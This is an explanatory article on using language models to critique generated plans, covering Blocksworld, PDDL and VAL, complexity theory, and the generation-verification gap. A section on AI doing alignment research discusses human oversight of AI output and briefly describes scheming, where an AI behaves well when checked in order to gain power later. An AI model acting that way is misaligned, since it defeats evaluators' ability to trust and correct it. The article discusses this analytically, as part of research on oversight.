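# Language Models as Critics of Generated Plans, and the Claim That Checking Is Easier Than Producing

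## Plans, planners and critics

In artificial intelligence, a plan is a sequence of actions meant to lead from a starting situation to a goal, and a planner is any system that produces one. For decades most planners were search programs that worked on a formal description of the task. In the early 2020s researchers began asking language models, the systems behind chatbots such as ChatGPT, to write plans. A language model's plan can read well but be impossible to carry out, so many systems pair a *generator*, a model or program that proposes plans, with a *critic*, which judges them. The critic may be an ordinary program, a second language model, or a vision-language model, which takes images or video together with text. It may also be the same model that wrote the plan, in which case researchers call the process self-critique. Other names for a critic include verifier, discriminator and judge.

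A system can use a critic's judgment to choose one of several plans, send a plan back for revision, or train a robot. People usually expect this to work because checking an answer seems easier than producing one. A toy problem with three blocks shows what checking a plan involves.

### A task with three blocks

Blocksworld is a test domain in which a single hand restacks blocks on a table, one at a time. It is one of the two starting domains in *PlanBench* (Valmeekam, Olmo and colleagues, 2022), a collection of planning tests for language models. The version here has a red, a blue and a yellow block. At the start, the yellow block is on the red one, the red and blue blocks are on the table, and the hand is empty. The goal is a tower with red on blue and blue on yellow.

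The hand has four actions. Each has *preconditions*, the facts that must hold before it can happen, and *effects*, the facts it makes true or false. A block is "clear" when no other block sits on it and the hand is not holding it.

| Action | Preconditions | Becomes true | Becomes false |
|---|---|---|---|
| Pick up X | X is on the table; X is clear; hand is empty | hand holds X | X is on the table; X is clear; hand is empty |
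| Put down X | hand holds X | X is on the table; X is clear; hand is empty | hand holds X |
| Stack X on Y | hand holds X; Y is clear | X is on Y; X is clear; hand is empty | hand holds X; Y is clear |
| Unstack X from Y | X is on Y; X is clear; hand is empty | hand holds X; Y is clear | X is on Y; X is clear; hand is empty |

Checking a plan means starting from the initial situation, seeing whether the first action's preconditions hold, applying its effects, and then doing the same for each later action in the situation left by the previous one.

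| Step | Action | Why the action is possible | Situation afterwards |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | Unstack yellow from red | yellow is on red and clear; hand is empty | hand holds yellow; red and blue are on the table and clear |
| 2 | Put down yellow | hand holds yellow | all three are on the table and clear; hand is empty |
| 3 | Pick up blue | blue is on the table and clear; hand is empty | hand holds blue; red and yellow are on the table and clear |
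| 4 | Stack blue on yellow | hand holds blue; yellow is clear | blue is on yellow; red is on the table; blue and red are clear; hand is empty |
| 5 | Pick up red | red is on the table and clear; hand is empty | hand holds red; blue is on yellow and clear |
| 6 | Stack red on blue | hand holds red; blue is clear | red is on blue; blue is on yellow; hand is empty |

Both parts of the goal hold at the end, so the plan is valid.

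A shorter plan is to pick up blue, stack blue on yellow, pick up red, and stack red on blue. It looks sensible, and its last two steps match those of the valid plan. Step 1 works because blue is clear and on the table. Step 2 works because the hand is holding blue and yellow is clear, but yellow is still on red, so red now has two blocks on top of it. Step 3 fails because red must be clear before it can be picked up. The check stops there, regardless of step 4. The mistake is easy to miss partly because half of the goal, blue on yellow, is already in place when the plan fails.

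A plan can also break no rules and still miss its goal. For example, a planner might unstack yellow, put it down, pick up red and stack it on blue. Each action is possible, but blue is still on the table at the end. In the 1970s, Gerald Sussman described this arrangement of blocks as a problem for planners that finish one part of a goal before starting on the next.

### PDDL and VAL

Programs need the task in an unambiguous form. The standard one is PDDL, the Planning Domain Definition Language, which Drew McDermott and colleagues introduced in 1998 for a competition between planners. A PDDL task consists of a *domain*, which lists the kinds of facts and the actions with their preconditions and effects, and a *problem*, which lists the objects, the starting facts and the goal. *On the Planning Abilities of Large Language Models* (Valmeekam, Sreedharan and colleagues, 2023) gave language models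 a Blocksworld domain in which the precondition for picking up a block is `(and (clear ?ob) (ontable ?ob) (handempty))`, where `?ob` stands for any block.

The check in the table above then becomes a few lines of set arithmetic. Write $s$ for the set of facts true at some moment. An action $a$ is possible in $s$ if its preconditions are all there, $pre(a) \subseteq s$, and it leads to the new set

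$$s' = (s \setminus del(a)) \cup add(a),$$

where $del(a)$ and $add(a)$ are the facts it makes false and true. A plan is valid if each action is possible in the state that the previous one produced, and the last state contains every goal fact.

An *exact checker* is a program that accepts a plan only if it is valid in this sense. The standard one is VAL, which Howey, Long and Fox describe in *VAL* (2004). They first built it to check several thousand plans from entrants in a planning competition. VAL needs the domain, the problem and the plan in formal notation. It can check a plan without comparing it to a model answer, which matters because a task can have many valid plans.

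VAL's simplest mode reports only that a plan has failed. A more detailed mode lists the failed actions, and a further one prints repair advice. For the four-step plan above, the advice would be roughly "make it true, before step 3, that red is clear". It would not include the actions needed to achieve that, and finding them can be a planning problem of its own, as Howey and colleagues point out.

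VAL's guarantee is strong but conditional. If it accepts a plan, the plan reaches the goal in the world that the PDDL files describe. If the real yellow block is too heavy for the hand but the files omit this, VAL will still accept the six-step plan. *Toward Safe LLM Agents* (2026) identifies getting the meaning right, rather than the syntax, as the main difficulty when a language model writes these files. The guarantee also depends on VAL's own code implementing PDDL correctly. For tasks whose quantities change continuously, such as the charge of a spacecraft battery, the check involves differential equations, and the 2004 version could handle only certain classes of them.

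A valid plan can still be a poor one. Adding "pick up yellow, put down yellow" after step 2 of the valid plan lengthens it to eight steps, but it remains valid. *ProtoReasoning* (2025) also uses a conventional planner to compute the lowest achievable cost, and accepts only plans that pass VAL and match that cost.

Many tasks that people give to language models, such as planning a wedding, have no PDDL description that sets out the preconditions of each action. Valmeekam and colleagues complain that human judges of such plans often give the benefit of the doubt to one that is plausible but could not be executed. Language models are attractive as critics mostly for these tasks, because they need only a description in ordinary words.

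### How one model can write and judge

A language model works on *tokens*, which are words or pieces of words. Given some text, it assigns every token in its vocabulary a probability of coming next. To produce text, a program picks a token according to these probabilities, adds it to the end, and runs the model again on the longer text.

The same next-word probabilities can express a judgment. Teaching slides from Bryn Mawr College (2025) show how to classify the sentiment of a sentence: give the model a text ending in "The sentiment of the sentence 'I like Jackie Chan' is:" and compare the probabilities of "positive" and "negative" as the next word. A model can produce or judge a plan in the same way. If the text describes the three blocks and ends in "My plan is as follows", a likely continuation is a list of actions. If it also contains the four-step plan and ends by asking whether that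 plan is correct, a likely continuation is "yes" or "no".

A language model produces and checks plans in the same way, by predicting tokens, and only the input text differs. Unlike the plan validator VAL, it has no built-in procedure for keeping and updating a list of facts. It can write out such a list step by step if prompted, but it predicts each line of the list too, so any line can be wrong.

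### What a critic returns

A *verdict* is a yes or no on whether the plan is right. For the four-step plan the correct verdict is "invalid".

A *score* is a number that ranks plans from worse to better. A critic might give the four-step plan 0.3 and the six-step plan 0.9. The number can be a mark on a scale, such as the 1-to-20 scale in the prompt from *LLM-as-a-Verifier* (Kwok, Li and colleagues, 2026). It can also be the probability that the model assigns to "Yes" as the next token when asked whether the plan is correct. Choosing a cut-off turns a score into a verdict.

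A *comment* is a written account of what is wrong, such as "step 3 picks up the red block while the yellow block is on it". Comments vary in detail. In *Can Large Language Models Really Improve by Self-critiquing Their Own Plans?*, Valmeekam, Marquez and Kambhampati (2023) distinguish between a bare "invalid", a report of the first impossible action with its unmet preconditions, and a report of every such action. Unlike a verdict, a comment can also contradict itself. *On the Self-Verification Limitations of Large Language Models* (2024) reproduces a language model's comment in which the blue block is on top of the red block and, a sentence later, on top of the yellow one.

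Critics also differ in how much of an answer they check. *Trust but Verify! A Survey on Verification Design for Test-time Scaling* (Venktesh, Rathee and Anand, 2025) separates critics that judge only the final outcome from those that judge each step.

### How a planner uses the critic

*When is Tree Search Useful for LLM Planning?* (Chen, White and colleagues, 2024) sorts the ways of combining a generator with a critic into three types.

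*Re-ranking* means generating several complete plans and keeping the one with the highest score. With the scores above, the planner would discard the four-step plan and return the six-step one. Only the order of the scores matters, so a critic that overrates every plan by the same amount doesn't change which plan is kept.

*Iterative correction* means revising a plan repeatedly in response to the critic. The generator proposes the four-step plan, the critic reports that red is not clear at step 3, and the generator produces a new plan that moves yellow out of the way first. The loop needs a stopping rule. Chen and colleagues stop after ten rounds, or sooner if a plan scores above 0.99 or three rounds in a row bring no improvement.

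*Tree search* builds plans step by step, extending the partial plans that score highest. At the start of the blocks task, only two actions are possible, unstacking yellow and picking up blue, and the critic scores both. If it gives a higher score to picking up blue, which looks like progress, the search first explores a branch that is likely to bury the red block deeper, though it can return to the other branch later.

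Partial plans are hard to judge. VAL would correctly reject the first two steps of the valid plan because they do not reach the goal, but the rejection would not show that they are a good beginning. Chen and colleagues address this by having the generator complete each partial plan in several ways. The critic scores the completed plans, and the new step gets the best of their scores.

### Two ways for a verdict to be wrong

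A plan is either valid or not, and a critic either approves it or turns it down. That leaves four possible outcomes.

| | The plan is valid | The plan is invalid |
|---|---|---|
| The critic approves | correct acceptance | **false acceptance** |
| The critic rejects | **false rejection** | correct rejection |

A critic makes a false acceptance, usually called a false positive in the papers, when it approves the four-step blocks plan. It makes a false rejection, or false negative, when it rejects the six-step plan.

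The two errors need separate counts because overall accuracy can hide how often each occurs. Suppose a generator writes 100 plans, of which 20 are valid, and the critic approves 18 of the valid plans and 12 of the 80 invalid ones. It judges 86 of the 100 plans correctly. Its false acceptance rate, the share of invalid plans it approves, is 12 in 80, or 15 percent. Its false rejection rate, the share of valid plans it rejects, is 2 in 20, or 10 percent. Yet 12 of the 30 plans it approved, or 40 percent, are invalid. With a worse generator, more of the plans reaching the critic would be invalid, and so would a larger share of the plans it approves, even if the critic stayed the same.

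The errors also have different effects in a loop that stops at the first approval. A false rejection adds another round, and makes the loop fail only if the rounds run out before the planner produces another valid plan. A false acceptance ends the loop with a plan that does not work.

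## Why checking a plan should be easier than producing one

Checking the six-step blocks plan takes 16 lookups, one for each of its 14 preconditions and one for each of the two goal facts. To produce the plan, a planner must choose which actions to take, and picking up the blue block first is a bad choice. The expectation that checking is generally easier comes from complexity theory, the branch of computer science that studies how the time and memory a problem requires grow with its size.

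### P and NP

Computer scientists usually count an algorithm as fast if it runs in *polynomial time*: for an input of size $n$, it takes at most about $n^k$ steps for some fixed $k$. P is the class of yes-or-no problems that some algorithm solves in polynomial time. NP is the class of yes-or-no problems in which every "yes" has a short proof, or *certificate*, that an algorithm can check in polynomial time. In symbols, a problem $L$ is in NP if there are a polynomial-time checker $V$ and a polynomial $p$ such that

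$$x \in L \iff \text{there is a } c \text{ with } |c| \le p(|x|) \text{ and } V(x,c) = \text{yes}.$$

Graph coloring is a standard example. The question is whether one can color the points of a network with, say, three colors so that no two linked points share a color. The coloring itself is the certificate, and checking it means looking at each link once. Nobody knows a polynomial-time algorithm that finds such a coloring for every network that has one.

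Every problem in P is also in NP, because a checker can ignore the certificate and solve the problem itself. The P versus NP question is whether the two classes are the same, and it was still open in December 2026. Most computer scientists believe that they differ. If they do, then for some problems checking a solution is fast and finding one is not.

This claim is narrower than "checking is easier than producing". It concerns the hardest instances of problems whose solutions are fast to check, and those instances may be rare in practice. It also covers only "yes" answers. A coloring proves that three colors are enough for a network, but nobody knows a comparably short kind of proof that works for every network that needs more than three.

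### Plans of exponential length

In the blocks example, actions have preconditions and add or remove facts. This planning formalism is called STRIPS, after a planner from 1971. Checking a STRIPS plan takes time roughly proportional to its length, since each action requires only a few lookups and updates. Planning would therefore be in NP, with the plan as the certificate, if plans were always short, but some are long.

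Suppose a row of lamps is all off and the goal is to have them all on. A lamp can be switched on only when every lamp to its left is on, and switching it on switches all of those off. With three lamps, the shortest plan has seven actions. Writing 1 for on and 0 for off, the row goes through 000, 100, 010, 110, 001, 101, 011 and 111, with only one action possible at each point. Each extra lamp doubles the number of actions and adds one, so thirty lamps require 1,073,741,823 actions. A checker could go through that plan at a steady pace, but it would take about a billion steps, even though the description of the task fits on a page or two.

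Bylander (1994), in *The Computational Complexity of Propositional STRIPS Planning*, showed that deciding whether a STRIPS task has a plan is PSPACE-complete. PSPACE is the class of problems that an algorithm can solve with a polynomial amount of memory, however long it takes, and it contains all of NP. "Complete" means that the problem is among the hardest in the class, so a fast algorithm for it would give fast algorithms for everything else in PSPACE.

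The proof of the memory bound uses repeated halving. With $n$ facts there are at most $2^n$ situations, so a task that has a plan has one with fewer than $2^n$ steps. To find out whether situation B is reachable from situation A in $N$ steps, the algorithm tries every possible halfway situation M and checks whether M is reachable from A, and B from M, in $N/2$ steps. It splits each of those checks in the same way, and after about $n$ halvings each check involves a single action. The algorithm may run for an extremely long time, but it only has to store about $n$ situations at once. To prove the other half of the result, Bylander translated the workings of any computer with polynomial memory into planning actions, so that a plan exists exactly when the computer would output "yes".

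Planning remains PSPACE-complete even if every action has at most two preconditions and two effects. Edelkamp, Fink and colleagues (2026) start from this result in *Intermediate Results on the Complexity of STRIPS¹₁* and study still simpler actions. Banning actions from removing facts helps more. If actions can only add facts, no useful plan has more steps than there are facts to add, so the problem is in NP. It is still NP-complete, which means it is among the hardest problems in NP. NP and PSPACE are believed to be different, but this is unproven, as it is for P and NP. Bylander noted in 1994 that nobody had proved even P and PSPACE to be different.

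Tasks that need billions of steps hardly matter for a language model that writes out its plans. A useful question is whether a task has a plan of at most a few hundred steps, or more generally one whose length is polynomial in the size of the task. That question is in NP, so by the textbook argument such a plan is fast to check and, for some families of tasks, presumably slow to find.

However, the argument does not apply to partial plans, which tree search depends on judging. Deciding whether two steps are a good beginning amounts to deciding whether the goal is still reachable from the situation they lead to. That is the original planning problem with a new starting point, so judging a partial plan is not necessarily easier than producing a plan.

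### Blocksworld is an exception

Researchers most often use Blocksworld to test language models on planning, and it looks like a hard search problem. Three blocks can be arranged on a table in 13 ways, and ten blocks in 58,941,091.

But a planner can avoid searching through them by putting every block on the table and then building the goal towers from the bottom up. Gupta and Nau (1992), in *On the complexity of blocks-world planning*, showed that this takes at most two moves per block and that a program can write down the plan in time proportional to the size of the task. They count carrying a block from one place to another as one move. The version with four actions counts lifting the block and setting it down separately, so the limit becomes four actions per block. For the red, blue and yellow blocks, this method gives the six-step plan, because yellow is the only block not already on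 the table.

Gupta and Nau proved that finding the *shortest* plan is NP-hard, meaning at least as hard as every problem in NP, and traced the difficulty to what they call deadlocks. Suppose block A is above C and has to end up above E, while D is above E and has to end up above C. Neither can go straight to its final place, so one of them has to be moved to the table first. When many deadlocks overlap, moving one block aside can resolve several of them, and the hard part is finding the smallest set of blocks to move. The three-block problem, though known as an awkward case for planners, contains no deadlock, and the simple procedure in their paper solves it in the fewest possible moves.

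So the gap between checking and producing depends on what the test asks for:

| Task in Blocksworld | Producing a plan | Checking it |
|---|---|---|
| Any valid plan | fast | fast |
| A valid plan within a given number of moves | NP-hard | fast |
| A plan, with the claim that no shorter one exists | NP-hard | no fast method known |

Checking loses most of its advantage in the last row, because the checker has to rule out every shorter plan, and a plan's validity is no evidence that shorter plans fail.

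Most Blocksworld tests of language models accept any valid plan, and a short program can produce or check such a plan almost instantly. Complexity theory therefore gives little reason to expect a model to check these plans better than it produces them, and a model that does no better at checking would not contradict the theory. A domain such as graph coloring, where producing a solution is hard in the formal sense, is a fairer test of the argument. In a Blocksworld variant with limited table space and blocks of different sizes, the shortest plan can be exponentially long.

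### A program that halts

*Verification Is Not Easier Than Generation In General* (Wentworth, 2022) points out a more basic limit of the argument. P ≠ NP would only mean that checking is easier than producing *among problems whose solutions are easy to check*. Outside that class, checking can be harder. Wentworth's example is a program that halts, meaning that it eventually finishes instead of running forever. Writing one is easy, since a single line that prints a word will do. But Alan Turing proved in 1936 that no algorithm can determine, for every program, whether it halts.

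Commenters under Wentworth's post replied that the example changes the question. In P versus NP, the solver has to solve a problem that someone else sets. With halting programs, the producer may pick any convenient program, while the checker has to handle every program. The producer can also make the checker's job easier by providing evidence. One commenter mentioned semiprimes, numbers that are the product of two primes. Multiplying two large primes is easy, but recognizing the result as a semiprime is, as far as anyone knows, very hard. A checker who is also given the two primes can confirm the claim quickly.

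Paul Christiano, who helped develop the method of training language models on human feedback, replied in the same thread that a checker doesn't have to settle every case. Someone who asks for a pile of sand more than six inches tall and gets one that is barely taller can ask for a taller pile, just as someone who gets a baffling program can ask for one that obviously halts. Wentworth answered that this is less reassuring against an adversary who looks for programs that seem obviously fine but aren't.

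Both points apply to critics of plans. A critic that sends back whatever it finds hard to follow will make more false rejections but fewer false acceptances. In a loop that is often a good trade, because a false rejection usually just means another round. But this only helps with plans that look doubtful. The shorter blocks plan, which buries red under two blocks, looks fine to a careless reader, who would accept it. Plausible failures like this can occur even when the generator isn't trying to deceive the critic. If a generator produces many plans and a critic picks the most appealing one, selection alone will turn them up.

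The halting example has little force against plans with formal rules, because the task comes from outside, the plan is finite, and a checker that simulates it always finishes. A commenter on Wentworth's post raised a harder problem, which is how to check that a plan does *not* contain some hidden danger. Pointing to a danger proves that there is one, but nothing in the plan similarly proves that it is safe, so the checker has to rule out every way the plan might do harm. Here too, a "no" answer lacks a certificate, even though "no" is the answer people want.

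### Judging research

The dispute matters in practice for alignment because several AI companies hope to have AI systems do much of the research on keeping AI safe, with people mostly judging the results. Jan Leike, who led alignment research at OpenAI at the time, defended this plan in *Why I'm optimistic about our alignment approach* (2022), under the heading "Evaluation is easier than generation". He started from P and NP and then gave everyday examples: spectators can tell who is winning a match they could never play, buyers can compare smartphones they could never build, and employers can judge work in far less time than it takes to do.

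The most detailed of these cases is peer review at NeurIPS, a large machine learning conference. Leike estimated that a paper takes more than 1,000 hours to produce and about 12 to review. In an experiment where two committees judged the same papers independently, they agreed on 77 percent of the decisions to accept or reject. By comparison, two committees that each accepted a quarter of the papers at random would agree on 62.5 percent, because most papers would get two rejections. Agreement also doesn't show that the decisions were correct, since both committees can be impressed by the same weak paper. The experiment does support the modest version of the claim, that 12 hours of reading yield some information about 1,000 hours of work.

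Leike also listed exceptions. Signing one's name is easier than telling whether a signature is genuine, and encrypting a picture of a dog is far easier than recognizing that some scrambled data is an encrypted picture of a dog. The exception most relevant to plans is computer code that must be reviewed before anyone runs it, because it might do harm. Finding a hidden flaw just by reading the code could take longer than writing the program from scratch. A similar problem arises with a robot's plan if trying it out could break something.

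Christiano defended the principle with more qualification. In the comments on Wentworth's earlier post, he granted that in plenty of cases checking is no easier than producing, but asked how much checking delegation requires. Wentworth had argued that peer review looks easy only because reviewers are allowed to miss errors, and that almost nobody would feel competent to review if missing one carried the death penalty. Christiano replied that nobody would feel competent to write papers under that penalty either, and that delegating work requires only a decent chance of catching fraud.

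Christiano also distinguished finding flaws from confirming them. Finding a flaw in a program is hard because an attacker can hide it anywhere, so a defender has to look everywhere. Confirming a flaw that somebody has pointed out is usually easy, and an AI system could do the pointing out. This is roughly the argument for critics that write comments instead of giving only verdicts. A comment such as "Step 3 picks up red while blue is on yellow and yellow is on red" takes seconds to confirm. Another participant in the thread noted that confirmed flaws help improve the work, but when the critic stops reporting them, it is unclear whether none remain or the critic can't find any more.

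Two years later, Wentworth (2024), in *My AI Model Delta Compared To Christiano*, called this their central disagreement and used household goods as an example. According to Wentworth, thorough research into any object in the house, such as a keyboard or a refrigerator, will usually reveal a flaw that the buyer never thought to look for and that would have been worth paying to fix. Makers have little reason to fix such flaws because they don't affect what people buy. Similarly, people who delegate research to AI would get work with flaws where they don't know to look.

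This is thin evidence. Wentworth conceded that testing the claim would take a lot of work, because it means studying many different products in depth. A commenter reported the opposite experience, that looking into popular products mostly turns up clever features the buyer could never have invented. Both may be right, because a refrigerator can be much better than anything its owner could build and still have a defect the owner can't see. In that case checking is easier than producing, but the owner still can't check well enough to catch the defect.

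The argument does cover problems that complexity theory leaves out, those with no written criterion for a right answer. A problem in NP comes with such a criterion. In the comments, Wentworth gave the example of choosing the best refrigerator by one's own long-term values, and said this is outside NP because nobody could write down the test that the right refrigerator has to pass. Another commenter objected, correctly, that this isn't a matter of computing time. Without a written criterion, there is no formal problem for a complexity class to contain. Most of the plans that people want from a language model also lack a written criterion.

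How much this worry applies depends on the kind of work. In a 2025 essay on automating alignment research, the philosopher Carlsmith divides research by how people can evaluate it. In "number-go-up" work, people check whether an exact measurement improved. In "normal science", which for Carlsmith includes mathematics, they can run experiments, test predictions and check proofs. In "conceptual research", such as philosophy or forecasting the distant future, they can mostly just think about it, and people have a much weaker record of reaching agreement that way. Carlsmith is optimistic about handing over the first two kinds to AI and would use the results to get better at judging the third.

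Plans also differ in how they can be checked. A program can check a Blocksworld plan against formal rules. People can check a plan for folding a shirt by following it and looking at the shirt. With a ten-year plan to reform a school system, they can do little more than think it through.

Carlsmith also points out that people seldom judge a product in isolation from the process behind it. For instance, they consider how the same AI system did on tasks where they could check the answers. They can't rely on that record if the system is *scheming*, meaning that it deliberately behaves well where people can check it in order to gain power later. Evaluators then need a much higher standard, because good results on the plans they can check are weak evidence about the plans they can't.

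### Wei's five conditions

The researcher Jason Wei turned the same asymmetry into a prediction about which abilities AI systems will acquire. Wei (2025), in *Asymmetry of verification and verifier’s law*, stated it as follows: the ease of training AI on a task is proportional to how verifiable the task is. "Verifiable" has five parts here:

1. Everyone agrees on what a good solution is.
2. Checking a solution takes only seconds.
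3. Many solutions can go through the check at the same time.
4. The result of the check tracks the real quality of the solution closely.
5. The check can rank solutions, instead of only passing or failing them.

Plans with a formal description meet most of the conditions on this list. A plan validator such as VAL is fast, can check any number of plans, and gives the same verdict every time. It falls short on the fifth condition because it marks a plan "invalid" whether the plan fails at the first step or the last. Wei's remedy is to measure the share of valid plans over many attempts, which can rise gradually. Plans without a formal description can miss every condition except the third. A language-model critic is an attempt to supply the second and fifth, speed and graded scores, for such plans. It is still unclear whether it also supplies the fourth, because its scores can have little to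 do with whether the plan works.

Wei gives examples where checking is easier than producing and examples where it isn't. A sudoku is much quicker to check than to solve, but checking the sum of two 900-digit numbers takes about as long as adding them. Finding out whether a diet of bison and broccoli is healthy takes years, while proposing it takes a second. Preparation can also make checking easier. An answer key makes a mathematics problem trivial to mark, and a good set of test cases does much the same for a program. For planning, the preparation is writing the PDDL description, which can be a lot of work but has to be done only once for each domain. After that, every plan is easy to check.

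The support for the law is weaker than its name suggests. Wei observes that AI has solved most proposed benchmarks, and that nearly all popular benchmarks meet the first four conditions. But Wei also notes that benchmarks that don't meet them would struggle to become popular, so the evidence includes few hard-to-check tasks that could have counted against the law. The law is also about training. An exact check makes it easier to train a good generator, but that generator could become very good at a task without becoming a good judge of other planners' attempts.

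### Retrieval and written-out steps

The argument so far is about tasks in general, but a task that is easier in theory may not be easier for a particular machine. A pocket calculator, for example, multiplies two numbers as easily as it adds them, whatever the theoretical complexity of the two operations. Subbarao Kambhampati's group at Arizona State University makes this kind of objection to language models as critics. The group's paper *On the Self-Verification Limitations of Large Language Models* argues that the complexity of a task should be "largely irrelevant" to how well a language model does, to the extent that the model is doing approximate retrieval.

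Kambhampati (2024), in *Can Large Language Models Reason and Plan?*, contrasts a language model with a database, which returns exactly what someone stored in it. The model instead reconstructs something likely from patterns in its training text. On this view, a model that answers "yes, the plan is correct" has produced a likely continuation of the text before it, without following the plan through. Whether a model is better at producing plans or checking them then depends on how well its training text covers each task. The web has many more finished plans than careful refutations of bad ones, so models could even be worse at checking.

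One way to test for retrieval is to make it harder without changing the task. Mystery Blocksworld, which the group also uses, keeps the rules of ordinary Blocksworld but gives the actions and facts unrelated names. The new names make no difference to a program that simulates the plan.

The structure of current language models gives a reason to take the objection seriously when a model answers at once. Nearly all of them are transformers, networks that pass the text through a fixed number of layers for every token they produce. Each layer processes all the tokens of a plan in parallel, but the number of stages that can build on one another is the same for a plan of six steps as for one of six hundred. *On the Expressive Power of Transformers* (Kolaitis and Sengupta, 2026) surveys the consequences of this limit by comparing transformers to circuits of limited depth. Following a plan seems to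 require more successive stages as the plan gets longer, since the situation after step 40 depends on the situation after step 39.

The main reply is that a model doesn't have to answer at once. It can write down the situation after each action, and every token it writes gives it another pass through the layers, with the earlier notes available to read. Merrill and Sabharwal (2023), in *The Expressive Power of Transformers with Chain of Thought*, proved how much this adds. (A chain of thought is text that a model writes before its answer.) They studied idealized transformers that write $t(n)$ tokens before answering an input of length $n$:

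| Tokens written before the answer | What some transformer can then do |
|---|---|
| none | only problems in a small class called TC⁰, which probably excludes simulating every finite-state machine |
| about $\log n$ | little more |
| proportional to $n$ | simulate any finite-state machine |
| polynomial in $n$ | exactly the problems in P |

A finite-state machine reads symbols one by one and moves between a fixed number of states. Checking plans for a fixed set of blocks works the same way, with situations as the states and actions as the symbols, so a language model can do it by writing out a number of tokens proportional to the length of the plan. If the number of blocks also grows, checking is still in P, and a polynomial number of tokens is enough. A model that writes these tokens can increase its computation in proportion to the plan, as VAL does, so it isn't confined to retrieval. According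 to Kolaitis and Sengupta, most modern language models do write intermediate reasoning of this kind.

Merrill and Sabharwal's theorems show what some setting of a transformer's weights can do, but they don't guarantee that training will find that setting. A trained model can still get one of the situations wrong as it writes them out. The reply removes an objection in principle, but whether models judge plans better than they generate them still has to be measured.

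In *On the Ability of Transformers to Verify Plans*, Sarrof, Du and colleagues (2026) studied when a transformer that answers immediately and has trained only on short plans can learn to check longer ones. The answer depends on a property they call *well-formed*, which means that whenever an action happens, each of its effects changes something. The four Blocksworld actions have this property. For example, picking up a block always makes an empty hand full.

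In a well-formed domain, a checker can count instead of simulating the plan. To track whether red is clear, it starts at 0 because yellow is on red, adds 1 for each action that clears red, and subtracts 1 for each action that covers or lifts it. In the six-step plan, unstacking yellow brings the count to 1, so picking up red at step 5 is possible. In the four-step plan, nothing clears red before step 3, so the count is still 0 and the plan fails. Parallel layers can compute the count because it doesn't depend on the order of the earlier actions.

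Counting fails when actions can be redundant. If adding a red ball to a bag that already holds one has no effect, then two additions and one removal leave a count of 1, although the bag may be empty. The checker has to find the *last* action that changed anything, and Sarrof and colleagues prove that, under their idealized model of training, transformers do not learn a way to do this that works for plans of every length. They trained small models on plans of 11 to 100 actions and tested them on plans of up to 200. On longer plans, the models stayed accurate in the well-formed domains but got worse in the domain with redundant actions. In a puzzle where pressing a lamp flips it and its neighbors, they did no better than chance. When the researchers rewrote the puzzle in well-formed terms, with a separate action for every combination of lamps, the models checked its plans perfectly.

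A task's difficulty affects how well a transformer performs, but the difference between P and PSPACE is the wrong measure of difficulty. Sarrof and colleagues agree with Kambhampati's group about this and warn against inferring relative performance from the two classes. The negative results from Sarrof and colleagues apply only to models that answer without a chain of thought.

### Given rules and the open world

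The argument from complexity theory assumes that the rules are written down, so the critic knows which facts exist, what each action does to them and which ones count as the goal. The critic can then check a plan by simulating it, and can go wrong only by losing track of the facts or stopping before the plan ends.

Suppose a household robot plans to clear a table by carrying the cups to the sink, fetching a wet cloth and wiping the surface. The robot can do every step, and the table will end up clean, but the cloth will smear the ink on a handwritten letter lying there. To catch this, a critic has to predict an effect that nobody listed. It also has to know that the smeared letter matters and that the damp patch left on the wood, which nobody listed either, does not. Going through the plan more carefully doesn't help if the critic never considers the ink.

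The generator has an advantage here that it lacks in Blocksworld. As a commenter on Wentworth's 2024 post observed, whoever produces something can stay within the part of a subject they understand, while whoever checks it has to deal with what they are given. For example, a cautious planner can write plans that only involve carrying cups, but a critic has to judge any plan it receives, including the one with the wet cloth.

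A critic has less to think about than a planner because it starts with a particular plan. "What could go wrong with a wet cloth on this table?" is an easier question than "What should the robot do?", provided the critic knows what water does to ink. If the same model writes and checks the plan without knowing this, it will approve the plan it wrote.

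## Whether language models judge better than they generate

Researchers have mostly used math problems, factual questions and puzzles to test whether language models judge better than they generate. Because these have known answers, researchers can count how often a model produces a right answer and how often it recognizes one.

### Defining the gap

*Self-critiquing models for assisting human evaluators* (Saunders, Yeh and colleagues, 2022) compared three abilities in language models at OpenAI: answering a question, telling whether an answer has a flaw, and writing a comment that points out the flaw. The main task was summarizing one aspect of a text. In one example, the text was a story about a king named Steve, and the answer described the setting as a medieval kingdom. A model should judge this answer flawed and comment that the kingdom is in a video game.

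If a model is better at recognizing flawed answers than at avoiding them, its verdicts can filter its own output. If it is better at recognizing flaws than at describing them, people who rely on its comments won't learn about some of the flaws it can recognize. Saunders and colleagues trained five GPT-3-style models, each on all the tasks together, so that no model would have more knowledge when criticizing than when answering. Larger models were generally better at criticizing their own answers, even though those answers were harder to criticize. But the gap between recognizing flaws and describing them showed no clear sign of narrowing as the models grew. Still, people who could see the comments found about 50 percent more flaws.

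The definition that most later work uses comes from Song, Zhang and colleagues (2024), in *Mind the Gap*. They let a generator $f$ produce many answers, let a critic $g$ score them, and give more weight to the answers that score well. In the simplest version, answers below a cut-off get weight 0 and the rest get weight 1. The *generation-verification gap* is the resulting change in accuracy,

$$\mathrm{gap}(f,g) = J(f_g) - J(f),$$

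where $J(f)$ is the accuracy of the original answers and $J(f_g)$ is the accuracy after reweighting. For self-critique, $f$ and $g$ are the same model.

Take the critic from the first section, which approves 90 percent of valid plans and 15 percent of invalid ones, and apply it to two generators:

| | Weak generator | Strong generator |
|---|---|---|
| Valid plans before filtering | 20 of 100 | 80 of 100 |
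| Plans the critic approves | 18 valid, 12 invalid | 72 valid, 3 invalid |
| Accuracy after filtering | 60% | 96% |
| Gap | 40 points | 16 points |
| Relative gap | 0.5 | 0.8 |

The critic is equally good in both columns, but the gap is much smaller in the second because the strong generator has less room to improve. Song and colleagues therefore also use a *relative gap*, which divides the improvement by the largest improvement possible. The weak generator gains 40 of a possible 80 points, and the strong one gains 16 of a possible 20. They calculate the relative gap for each question and average the results.

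On any one task, the gap is positive whenever the critic approves a larger share of the right answers than of the wrong ones. Even a critic that approves 55 percent of right answers and 45 percent of wrong ones meets this condition, though it would raise a generator's accuracy only from 50 to 55 percent. A positive gap therefore means that the model's judgments contain some information that its answers didn't already reflect, but not that the model is a good judge.

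Directly comparing a model's accuracy at planning with its accuracy at judging plans can mislead. Suppose a model gets 10 percent of its plans right and judges 60 percent of them correctly. Its accuracy is higher at judging, but rejecting every plan would be correct 90 percent of the time.

### Measurements from 2023 and 2024

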